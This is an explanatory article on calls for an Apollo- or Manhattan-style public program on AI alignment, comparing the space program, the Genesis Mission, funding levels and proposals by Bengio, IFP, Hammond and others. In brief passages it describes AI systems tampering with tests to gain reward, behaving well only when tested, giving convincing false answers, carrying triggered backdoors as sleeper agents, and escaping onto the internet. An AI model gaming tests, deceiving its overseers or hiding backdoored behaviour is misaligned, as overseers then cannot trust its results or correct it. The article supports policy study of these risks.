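# Calls for an Apollo-style government program on AI safety and alignment

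## What the Apollo program was and what people mean by an Apollo program for AI

An Apollo-style program on AI safety would be a public, civilian, government-funded effort with a deadline and one stated goal, to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. The model is the American Moon program of 1961 to 1972. Researchers, policy writers, technology executives and White House officials have used the comparison, but they mean different things by it. Some want the government to pay for research on keeping AI systems under control. Others want it to build more powerful AI, buy supercomputers, or use AI in laboratories.

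AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and the research on that problem. The problem arises because developers train a very large mathematical model on examples, then reward it for outputs that score well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. Training strengthens whatever internal processes produce high scores. If a coding system is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, it can get the reward by writing correct code or by tampering with the tests. More capable systems make the problem harder because they may recognize when they are being tested and behave well only then, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it would be for a bridge or a rocket engine. AI safety research is the wider field, which includes alignment, testing for dangerous abilities, interpretability (the study of what happens inside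 a model) and protection against misuse.

### The Moon program

In a speech to Congress on May 25, 1961, President John F. Kennedy set Apollo the goal of "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the decade was out. The Soviet Union had put Yuri Gagarin into orbit six weeks earlier, while the only American to have reached space, Alan Shepard, had made a short suborbital flight. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, Kennedy wanted a contest that the United States had a strong chance of winning, and chose the Moon after consulting Vice President Lyndon Johnson and NASA's administrator, James Webb. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface on July 20, 1969, five months before the deadline.

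Kennedy asked Congress for $531 million in the first year for his whole package of space projects and estimated that it would need another seven to nine billion dollars over the next five years. He said that going halfway would be worse than not going at all. To reach the program's single goal, he proposed developing liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side until it was certain which was better.

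Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* Dreier (2026) calculates in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* that the program's funding grew tenfold in its first few years and peaked at roughly $42 billion a year in today's money. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, because designing and testing the rockets and spacecraft cost more than flying them.

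Sources differ on NASA's peak share of the federal budget. *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a NASA history reproduced on the website American Spacecraft, gives 5.3 percent in 1965, when NASA's budget was $5.2 billion. CBS News' *Apollo 11*, relying on Dreier's analysis, gives about 4.4 percent in 1966. The higher figure implies a federal budget of about $98 billion, so it probably uses the older accounting method, which left out Social Security and other trust funds. By either figure, NASA received roughly one federal dollar in twenty. The Planetary Society puts NASA's 2026 share at 0.36 percent.

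NASA did only a small part of the work itself. Its staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966, while the number of contractor employees on the program grew from 36,500 to 376,700 by 1965, according to American Spacecraft. That is about ten contractor employees for every civil servant. A second NASA book, reproduced in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, gives slightly different figures for the peak, with 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA centers and 10,000 in universities. NASA spent 80 to 90 percent of its budget on contracts for goods and services. Its leaders thought contracting was good politics, and it was nearly the only way to use the engineers who already worked in the aerospace industry and universities. NASA directed the program itself and kept the new centers it built in Texas, Florida and Mississippi.

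The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)*, which NASA reproduces, established civilian control of American space activities before the Moon goal was set. It put a civilian agency, NASA, in charge, required the president to appoint its head from civilian life, and left weapons and military operations to the Department of Defense. The act also required NASA to give the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination" to its activities and results, but NASA had to pass discoveries of military value to the defense agencies and keep classified material out of its reports to Congress. The launches were still public. Kennedy saw this as a virtue, but he told Congress that the country was taking an additional risk by making the attempt "in full view of the world."

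### What proposers want to copy

People who invoke this history often cite five features of it: one goal, a deadline, public money, openness and central direction. A proposal can borrow one or two of these without the rest.

The looser word "moonshot" doesn't help readers tell which ones a writer has in mind. Mohsin (2026), in *The Science of Moonshots*, reports that several people at a meeting of the Federation of American Scientists found the term tired and overhyped, and she concludes that it has become a marketing label for ambitious science. She tries to make the word meaningful again by setting out what a successful moonshot needs: a goal that anyone can define, a clear route to it, and an organization in which somebody has the authority to make bets and is accountable for reaching the goal.

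Mohsin puts the most emphasis on having a feasible route to the goal. The Human Brain Project, a European effort, had a clear goal, to simulate an entire human brain on a computer. It spent €1 billion over ten years and advanced neuroscience, but ended in 2023 without the simulation. Scientists had objected from the start that the technology did not exist and was not close to existing. Mohsin argues that Apollo was in a much better position because a man had already orbited the Earth and the remaining problems mainly required time, money and organization. The Planetary Society adds that NASA had considered plans for a crewed landing as early as 1959, which is why it could answer Kennedy quickly.

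The Human Genome Project falls between these two cases and may be the most useful comparison for an alignment program. When it began in 1990, existing methods of reading DNA could not have scaled to a whole human genome, and many researchers criticized it for that reason. Its managers therefore made better sequencing technology their first target. So a program can start without a known way to reach its goal if finding one is an explicit early task and turns out to be possible. A large part of the dispute over the Apollo comparison is about whether alignment is in the position of Apollo, the genome project, or the brain project.

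Mohsin argues less for deadlines, but each of the three new moonshots she lists has a ten-year deadline. One is a zero-emission passenger flight from Washington to London. She does not include openness among her ingredients, and she counts the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, as a successful moonshot alongside Apollo. That seems historically right, since secrecy did not stop the bomb from working. But it means that anyone who calls for an *Apollo* program in particular, rather than any moonshot, needs to explain why civilian control and public results matter for AI.

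### Three programs under one name

In its narrowest sense, the label means a program whose goal is alignment itself. The government would pay for research, computing power and testing facilities, and success would mean something like a proven method for checking that a highly capable system does what its developers intend. The program could succeed without building a more powerful AI, although its researchers would need access to powerful ones. Several proposals for a crash program on alignment, meaning one that spends heavily to get results sooner than ordinary research funding would, cite the Manhattan Project instead of Apollo.

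Other writers want a national effort to build or spread artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work, with safety as at most one part of the plan. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) argues that Apollo, as an effort of the whole society, is the better model for an AGI "mega-project." Even if an AGI program and an alignment program shared a budget line and a slogan, they could work against each other, because the AGI program would hasten the arrival of the systems that the alignment program is supposed to make safe.

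The label's third use covers computing power and AI-assisted science. Its best-known advocate is Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. In 2024 Schmidt wrote in MIT Technology Review that the United States needed a national compute strategy, "an Apollo program for the age of AI." *Eric Schmidt*, a TIME profile (Bergengruen, 2024), also attributes the phrase to him.

The op-ed, which Government Technology reprinted as *America Needs Apollo Program for AI Race*, is mostly about hardware. Schmidt started with the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers and students computing power and data. Its planners had put the cost of a full version at $2.6 billion over six years, which Schmidt called far from enough. He wanted the government to own powerful AI supercomputers, for work ranging from classified intelligence to biology, and to rent commercial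 cloud computing alongside them. Older machines would pass to nonprofit and lower-intensity research as new ones arrived. To staff the program, he proposed making immigration easier, for example by exempting people with relevant doctorates from the cap on skilled-worker visas.

Schmidt took from Apollo the idea of a race that galvanizes a country. His plan has no single, checkable goal, no deadline and no total price, and it does not mention alignment. It was also not a plan to race toward superhuman AI. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Schmidt joined Alexandr Wang of Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in warning that a Manhattan Project approach to AI could backfire.

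### The Genesis Mission

The existing government program that comes closest to carrying the Apollo label is the Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), describes it as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program." Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called it the largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since Apollo, and the Washington Examiner ran the headline *Trump's moonshot*. But the order itself, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), likens the effort to the Manhattan Project and does not mention Apollo, so neither name is a good guide to the program's institutional design.

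The order is meant to speed up science with AI. It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform out of the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing and the government's scientific datasets. Researchers are to use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences, run AI agents that test hypotheses, and connect both to robotic laboratories. The order sets no goal equivalent to the Moon landing, and its deadlines are administrative, such as 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

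The order also committed no funding, as AIP, the American Institute of Physics, noted at the time. It made the work subject to whatever funds Congress had appropriated. In July 2026, Kratsios announced federal commitments of more than $5 billion from over 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy chose 278 projects, of which universities lead 168 and national laboratories lead 87. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 5,000 applications.

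Accounts differ on what the $5 billion covers. Skinner (2026), writing for the research-policy group SSTI, assigns "up to $5 billion" to the Energy Department's 278 awards alone and lists other agencies' money separately, including $400 million over four years from the National Science Foundation for 20 laboratories that scientists can program remotely. If Skinner is right, the government-wide total is more than $5 billion. In today's money, $5 billion is about an eighth of what Apollo cost in its peak year alone. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

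It is also unclear how much of this is new money. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Kennedy raised the same worry about Apollo in 1961, warning Congress that it might draw people and facilities away from other important work.

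None of the mission's national challenges concerns AI safety or alignment. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* has 26 titles, among them fusion, quantum algorithms, critical minerals, the electricity grid and nuclear cleanup. Two titles use the words "safer" or "safety", one about nuclear power and the other about the nuclear enterprise. The 18 challenges that the White House announced in July add subjects such as childhood cancer, chronic disease and veterans' health. Those listed under emerging threats deal with biological attacks, nuclear forensics and materials for nuclear deterrence. Nearly all the challenges use AI as a tool, while the ones on chips and data centers concern infrastructure that AI needs. The order's safeguards protect the platform and its data through classification rules, supply-chain and cybersecurity standards, and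 vetting of users. Some of the 297 projects may still produce methods that make AI models more reliable as a by-product, since scientists who rely on a model's predictions have reason to check them.

The Genesis Mission's vocabulary has moved closer to that of people who worry about AI. The Department of Energy now describes Genesis as harnessing "Super Intelligence" for science, while the term in the 2025 announcements was "AI." "Super Intelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, which alignment researchers most want to be able to control, but the department uses it to cover tools its laboratories already have.

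## The case for a large public program on alignment, and what it would cost

The Genesis Mission shows that a government can quickly find billions of dollars for AI research. Advocates of a public program on alignment generally argue that the problem is unsolved and that highly capable AI may arrive soon. They say companies will spend too little on the problem because most of the benefit of solving it goes to others. They also argue that governments can spend far more than charities, and that one large effort could bring together people and computing power that scattered small grants cannot. The proposals rely on these claims to different degrees, and they differ a good deal on who should run the program.

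### An unsolved problem and little time

Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the technology company AE Studio, argues in *How Trump can make AI safe* that nobody knows how to keep AI under human control. The article, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal around the start of Trump's second term, calls for a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" to fund "neglected, moonshot approaches to AI alignment," many of them at once, in both government and industry. The reasoning is that if nobody can tell which line of research will work, the program should fund many unusual ones and expect most to fail. Rosenblatt does not list the approaches, choose an agency to run the effort or give a sum. He also argues that the best alignment research makes AI more capable. That helps to sell the idea to a government worried about China, but it should trouble anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast.

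Bengio, Hinton and colleagues make a more careful case in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), published in *Science* in 2024. They argue that the open problems probably won't disappear as AI improves, and that companies can't solve them just by training bigger models. Capable systems can exploit weak oversight, for example by giving false but convincing answers. Yet only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Bengio and colleagues admit they don't know whether technical work can solve these problems in time. They argue for more spending because researchers have tried comparatively little so far, which is a good reason to expect some progress but a much weaker reason to expect a solution by a set date.

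Another argument is that the money should be spent early. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and paying customers. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage, so the same work protects more if it is done sooner. In one scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to early safety research cuts the chance to 51 percent. Gan assumed the 75 percent, so the 51 percent is not a forecast. The case for starting early does not depend on these numbers, but it assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will still apply to later ones.

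### Why companies might spend too little

The economic argument, which *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) makes in a footnote, is that safety is a public good and so may be underfunded by default. If a company publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, its competitors can use the method for free, so the company bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit.

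Companies still do some safety work. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, expects them to fix failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives customers bad answers or a self-driving car that crashes. Companies have less reason to pay for basic research into why models develop unexpected abilities, or for years of work on defenses against foreign governments. Kraprayoon also worries about harm that emerges when many AI agents interact, because it may be unclear which company is liable.

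Safety research also has to compete for computing power with serving customers and training stronger models. Gan's illustrative starting point gives safety just 5 percent of a company's computing power. Companies can promise more, and Gan notes that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superhuman AI, over four years. But outsiders would struggle to check such a promise, because safety and capability research can look much the same.

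OpenAI reasonably argues in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that some alignment work needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, so the labs are in the best position to do it. It also thinks independent researchers are valuable for theoretical and exploratory work, where companies often have no advantage. The public-good argument therefore seems strongest for basic research and weakest for work that soon makes companies' products more reliable.

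### Who would run the program

Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, describe an international AI Safety Project modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the multinational fusion experiment. They expect the American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups to lead it at first, with more countries joining later. The project would have its own engineers and computing power, negotiate access to the companies' models, and study how to build and deploy advanced AI so that it is reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues make the clearest case for concentrating safety research in one institution, arguing that its fame and excellent equipment could attract scientists who would not otherwise work on safety. They do not give a budget for the project.

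Ho and colleagues also explain how such a program could backfire. Safety researchers may do their best work next to the people building the systems, and a separate laboratory might draw them away. They suggest joint appointments to limit the damage. Companies may also refuse to share models that outsiders could copy. Testing for dangerous abilities often requires only the remote access that customers have. Interpretability research requires access to a model's internal workings, though the model doesn't always have to be the newest one.

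Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has called for public funding of AI safety research several times. In 2023 he told an American government advisory committee that AI needed "massive investments" in two kinds of research (Bengio, 2023, *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*). Academic laboratories would work on safety and governance openly, as Apollo did, while a network of independent non-profit laboratories would do classified research on defenses against AI systems that had escaped control or been built to do harm. A group of democracies would provide most of the network's funding, and pooling their money would let it afford expensive computing and compete for talent. In November 2025 Bengio told a London audience that state investment in research on AI risks was the "most important project for the future of humanity," according to Hersey (2025),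 *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*.

Byrd (2024), in *A+AI*, wants a "crash project" under international control, perhaps through the network of government AI safety institutes. In the near term, it would make language models more trustworthy and easier to explain, and improve the detection of faked images and audio. Aligning AI agents is a longer-term aim. Byrd accepts that researchers disagree about what safety means, so the project would start with a small team, including philosophers, to work out what to do before hiring quickly.

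The Institute for Progress (IFP) has the most concrete plan, which concerns "AI sleeper agents," models that behave normally until a particular phrase or condition sets off hidden behavior. An enemy could create one by slipping material into a model's training data. IFP cites Evan Hubinger's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained a model to write code with hidden flaws only when triggered, for example by a prompt that gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behavior.

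IFP proposes a new AI Security Office under the Departments of Commerce and Defense, starting with a $250 million pilot. Attacking teams would probe the leading companies' training processes for ways to plant such behavior, while defending teams would assess and develop tools to prevent it. If the pilot went well, Congress could expand it into a multi-year, multi-billion-dollar program. The office would employ fewer than 200 people and spend about 80 percent of its money outside the office, much as NASA relied on contractors for Apollo. IFP argues that the companies are too busy racing and each have too few specialists to do this work, and that nonprofits are too small. TrojAI, an existing intelligence research program, works on the right problem but on too small a scale.

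Planted sabotage is a narrower problem than alignment, because most worries about alignment concern behavior that nobody intended. But a tool that found planted triggers might also help find harmful behavior that arose by accident. Planted sabotage also suits a pilot well because, unlike most other alignment problems, it has a known answer. The attackers know what they planted, so they can check whether the defenders found it.

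### How the sums compare

A few years ago, governments seemed able to vastly outspend charities. Lee's *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* compares worldwide safety funding of $0.1 to $0.2 billion, a 2023 estimate, with an American military budget of about $800 billion. The comparison shows how much a rich country will spend on a threat it takes seriously. Lee also argues that anyone who accepts spending 8,000 times less on alignment must believe that the risk is 8,000 times smaller. Readers pointed out in the comments that this doesn't follow, because a budget should also depend on what the next dollar would achieve. Lee replied that AI spending would have to be drastically less effective to justify so large a gap.

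Private funding has since grown. A 2026 post on the blog The Counterfactual reports that the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave out $140 million the previous year. It also values the OpenAI Foundation's shareholding at $180 billion. Spending 5 percent of that each year would come to $9 billion, though the wealth is in shares rather than cash and the foundation may prefer other causes. Governments are no longer the only ones that could fund a multi-billion-dollar program. The better argument for public money may now be that it would give researchers more independence, since much of the new private wealth comes from the companies whose systems they would be examining.

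The nearest thing to a public alignment program is much smaller than an Apollo-style effort. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund grew from just over £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and supported 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each. One team is building an AI system designed to make its reasoning easier to inspect, another is applying the economics of incentives to AI, and a third is trying to make training more predictable.

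It is uncertain whether the project will continue beyond the initial £27 million. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said applications for another round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, a wider category than alignment. The U.S. government requested $3.1 billion for non-defense AI research in fiscal 2024, according to ExecutiveGov, which cites a publication by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. One-third of that is about $1.03 billion. The National Science Foundation alone requested $655 million for AI in fiscal 2026, and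 a third of that is $218 million.

Kraprayoon asks for less, and suggests that agencies could begin by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing $3.1 billion in AI research money, or $155 million to $310 million, into security and reliability. Kraprayoon also proposes a $40 million-a-year fellowship to support young researchers and recruit others to give out small grants quickly.

| Program or yardstick | Amount | Annual or one-off | Compared with the $250 million pilot |
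|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | One-off | One-seventh |
| Proposed research fellowship | $40 million | Annual | About one-sixth |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | $140 million | Annual | Just over half |
| Proposed AI Security Office pilot | $250 million | One-off | 1 |
| One-third of federal non-defense AI research | $1.0–1.1 billion | Annual | About 4 times |
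| Apollo's share of GDP, applied today | About $100 billion | Annual | 400 times |

The last row comes from Chessen and Martell, who put Apollo's cost at about 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year. That share of today's GDP is more than twice the inflation-adjusted $42 billion that Apollo cost in its peak year, because the American economy is much larger than it was in the 1960s. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* gives a higher figure, $244 billion a year, because it uses NASA's whole budget at its peak, about 0.8 percent of GDP. Nobody behind the alignment proposals above has asked for anything close to this much, and safety and security research is only one of seven aims in Chessen and Martell's plan. An alignment program could copy Apollo's civilian management, deadline and public results at a hundredth of the cost.

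### Whether the field could spend it

The usual objection to spending billions concerns absorptive capacity, or how much new money a field can spend well given its people, computing power and ideas. In 2024 Byrd estimated there were about 500 AI safety researchers and 50,000 to 100,000 other AI researchers. Byrd concluded that a crash project would need thousands or even tens of thousands of people, and that the world needed at least 15 times as many working on safety. Byrd's headcounts imply a larger increase, because safety researchers would have to number 25,000, or 50 times as many, to make up a third of the total alongside 50,000 others.

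The field has probably grown since then. The Counterfactual puts it at "a few thousand people" in 2026, but that figure covers everyone working on AI risk, so it doesn't show how much the number of researchers has grown. The post concludes that the field can't absorb billions in research funding, and favors spending the money on media campaigns and lobbying first.

The Alignment Project offers some evidence against that, at least for smaller sums. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. OpenAI described its grant as a way to fund more projects that reviewers had already approved, which suggests that there were more good proposals than money to fund them. At the average grant size, funding all 101 shortlisted projects would have cost about £45 million, and funding every application would have cost only about £360 million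 (roughly $480 million). Larger grants would attract more ambitious proposals, but these figures are not evidence that the field could quickly use $100 billion.

A shortage of grantmakers may explain part of the limit. The Counterfactual counts only 30 to 60 in the field, and just three of them handled Coefficient Giving's $140 million. Julian Hazell, who works there, says the team tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants without losing impact per dollar. That is the team's own assessment, but it is consistent with the field having more fundable work than people to review it. Kraprayoon's fellowship, which would recruit researchers to run fast grants, is meant to ease this shortage.

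Salaries could also be a large expense. The Counterfactual proposes matching the $500,000 to $1 million that senior researchers earn at AI companies. A thousand people at the top of that range would cost $1 billion a year, nearly all of the federal one-third. It is hard to know whether a thousand would move, and government pay rules would probably shift the hiring to contractors and nonprofits.

Ideas are harder to buy. One commenter on Lee's letter wrote, "It is not clear to me how to buy AI safety." Lee answered that if an enemy built drone swarms that defeated every known defense, a country would not cut its military budget while it waited for somebody to come up with a plan. The analogy seems right as an argument for funding exploration, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend. Byrd's plan to start small and grow is a more practical answer.

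### Buying computing power and automated research

A program that can't hire enough people could still buy computing power. Bengio and colleagues' warning about computing doesn't rule this out, because it concerned training bigger models, while safety researchers need chips to run experiments. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, Samuel Hammond also wants the government to pay for training runs with no obvious commercial value. But there is a limit to how much computing power the program should buy. Epoch AI calculates that three years of spending at NASA's peak share of GDP could pay for a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. A program with that much computing power could build the most advanced AI in the world, and would be under pressure to do so.

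Chips can also run AI systems that do research themselves. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight problems in AI research. The model proposed experiments, and a separate AI coder carried them out, using up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each problem became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as that standard (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 with a human expert. At $282 each, $250 million would pay for nearly 900,000 runs.

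This considerably weakens the objection about headcounts. Some research no longer needs a scarce expert to direct each experiment, and the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. It is less clear how much this applies to alignment. Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models problems that someone else had chosen, each with a quick and reliable score. When they withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, and the human experts used for comparison had still seen their scores. But much of alignment research lacks a trusted score. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, an automated researcher that optimizes for test results could make the model look safer without making it safer.

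Unlike the strongest human researchers, the models also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was luck. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human submissions didn't either, so this may reflect the small, well-defined problems more than a limit of AI. One area the problems covered was safety work, training models to resist prompts designed to make them misbehave. Jaffe and Sherburn did not publish a separate result for that area, and efficiency varied so widely between problems that the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

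The companies can also use automated researchers, and they have far more chips and mostly want stronger models. Lee argues that public spending would still help. Suppose a campaign for alignment funding added $1 billion to alignment and, as a side effect, $1 billion to capability research. On Lee's figures, alignment funding would rise at least sixfold, while capability funding, already $200 billion or more, would rise by at most half a percent. The argument's weak point is its assumption that alignment research produces only alignment. If Rosenblatt is right that the best alignment work also makes AI more capable, a single discovery could speed up the companies' work by much more than half a percent.

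## How an Apollo-style program would differ from a Manhattan Project

The best-known official call for a crash program on AI is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 members of the Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, approved the report.

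The Commission suggested that Congress authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also suggested that the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating," the top grade in the system that moves government orders ahead of a supplier's other business. The Commission did not ask for a secret laboratory or for the government to build AGI itself. It seems to have taken little from the Manhattan Project beyond urgency and public money. Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters story, that the Commission gave no specific investment strategies.

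The recommendation does not mention safety or alignment, although the Commission describes AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. In February 2025, Axios asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, how he had weighed the danger of losing control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way." That addresses who should own AGI, but owning it first is worth much less if the owner can't control it. Rosenblatt, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, accepted the Commission's project on the condition that it prioritized alignment.

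In the same interview, Kuiken described the space race, Apollo and the Manhattan Project as "all contracts with industry," so he saw little difference between the names. The aim of a Manhattan Project for AI is also unclear. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, observed that people who ask about one may want to advance the technology or to put guardrails around it.

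### An open program to build AGI

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, agreed with the Commission in an April 2025 Lawfare article that the United States should lead in AGI. But they thought the choice of model matters a great deal. They contrasted the Manhattan Project, a classified military effort to build one weapon, with Apollo, a public civilian effort whose technology had many uses. Their objection to the Manhattan model isn't about cost, since they put both programs at about the same share of GDP per year.

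Much of their argument is about public trust. Nuclear power has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, they write, yet people turned against it because they associated it with bombs and feared invisible radiation. They expect secret, militarized AGI to cause the same suspicion and to concentrate power in a few hands. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl also did a lot to turn people against nuclear power, so a visible AI accident might damage trust more than secrecy would.

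They also think a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing it first. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, not a "wonder weapon" that wins a conflict just by existing. Knowledge of how to build modern AI has been spreading around the world since 2017, so trying to restrict it would probably fail and would slow American progress.

Chessen and Martell warn that a contest to build the most data centers and power plants would favor China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and expands its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States does. They also warn that a military framing could start the arms race that Americans want to avoid. But China's advantage in electricity counts against any AGI mega-project, including their own, which calls for a rapid expansion of American energy production.

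Their program has seven objectives:

- spreading AI through schools, small businesses and the rest of society
- developing civilian uses, such as health care and education
- funding technical approaches that companies neglect
- safety and security research
- a national data infrastructure
- more energy
- diplomacy with China

The program focuses on AGI. Chessen and Martell want the safety research partly to protect expensive models from theft and partly to prevent accidents that would discourage people from using AI. Supporters of an alignment program can use their arguments for openness but would need a different program.

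### A Manhattan Project for safety

In the Politico essay *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, Samuel Hammond (2023) had already used the Manhattan Project name for a safety program. He gave the details a week later for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

Hammond believes that researchers know very little about how powerful AI goes wrong and can learn mainly by experimenting on it. Few outside scientists can study the insides of the companies' models, so he proposes that the government build its own data centers. It would also pay for training runs that the market would not fund. Some of the data centers would be top secret and "air-gapped," meaning disconnected from outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet. Researchers there could push models to their limits and deliberately train some to misbehave, to learn what deception or power-seeking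 looks like before it appears in a product.

Company leaders would have to take part. Officials at the Energy Department, or at another civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would oversee a joint venture in which the companies disclosed their plans in confidence, agreed on safety rules and worked together on alignment. Hammond hopes this would also calm the race between them. The rules would sort research into three tiers, like the safety levels of biology laboratories:

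- **Green:** work that uses or extends existing models, which covered nearly all commercial products in 2023. Companies would carry on as before.
- **Orange:** work such as training a model somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. Companies would have to disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.
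- **Red:** the largest training runs, which companies could carry out only inside the secured government data centers.

Hammond would use computing power as a rough dividing line, and lower the line as training became more efficient.

Hammond compares the red tier to "gain of function" research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. He thinks openness would be dangerous because if a laboratory makes harmful models and publishes them, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. A fully open program would have to forgo such experiments. But Hammond does not want secrecy everywhere. He would give academics testbeds for studying the insides of large models, because the science is so immature. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, a much older model, it found explanations that accounted for most of a neuron's behavior for only about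 1,000 of them.

Hammond expected several billion dollars to let the government study models years ahead of the market, at a time when GPT-4 had cost at most $200 million to train. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, investors in Stargate, a private data center venture, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion in 2025, while the whole Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money. On Hammond's budget, the government could no longer get far ahead of the companies, but it could still provide a secure place for experiments that no company should run alone.

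Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) applied the bomb project's name to safety, as Hammond did. It proposed a "San Francisco Project", as urgent as the original, that would gather leading scientists to work out how to build safe AI before AGI arrives.

### The two models compared

Hammond's plan combines civilian oversight with secrecy and compulsion, so it doesn't closely follow either the Apollo program or the Manhattan Project. Those two programs differed less in some respects than their reputations suggest.

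| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Secret until the bombing of Hiroshima | Public launches and mostly public results |
| Who was in charge | An Army general, Leslie Groves | A civilian agency, NASA |
| Who owned the results | The government | The government, though NASA could waive its rights to contractors' inventions |
| Role of companies | Built and ran plants under contract | Built most of the hardware under contract |
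| Foreign partners | Britain and Canada | Few, mainly for tracking stations and scientific experiments |
| Effect on an arms race | The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 | A contest for prestige, using technology with military uses |

Kuiken was right that companies did much of the work on both projects, but he left out that the government directed them. Sebastien Laye, an economist, points out in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated both projects and seldom used off-the-shelf parts. The contractors also had no bomb or Moon rocket of their own, whereas AI companies already own the most capable models and employ most of the people who know how to build them. A public program of either kind would therefore first need access to those models and people.

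An Apollo-style program could buy that access through contracts, while a Manhattan-style project could demand it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act allows the president to make companies accept contracts needed for national defense. The government might also use the act to take over the chip supply and so prevent large training runs outside its own project, though experts dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts.

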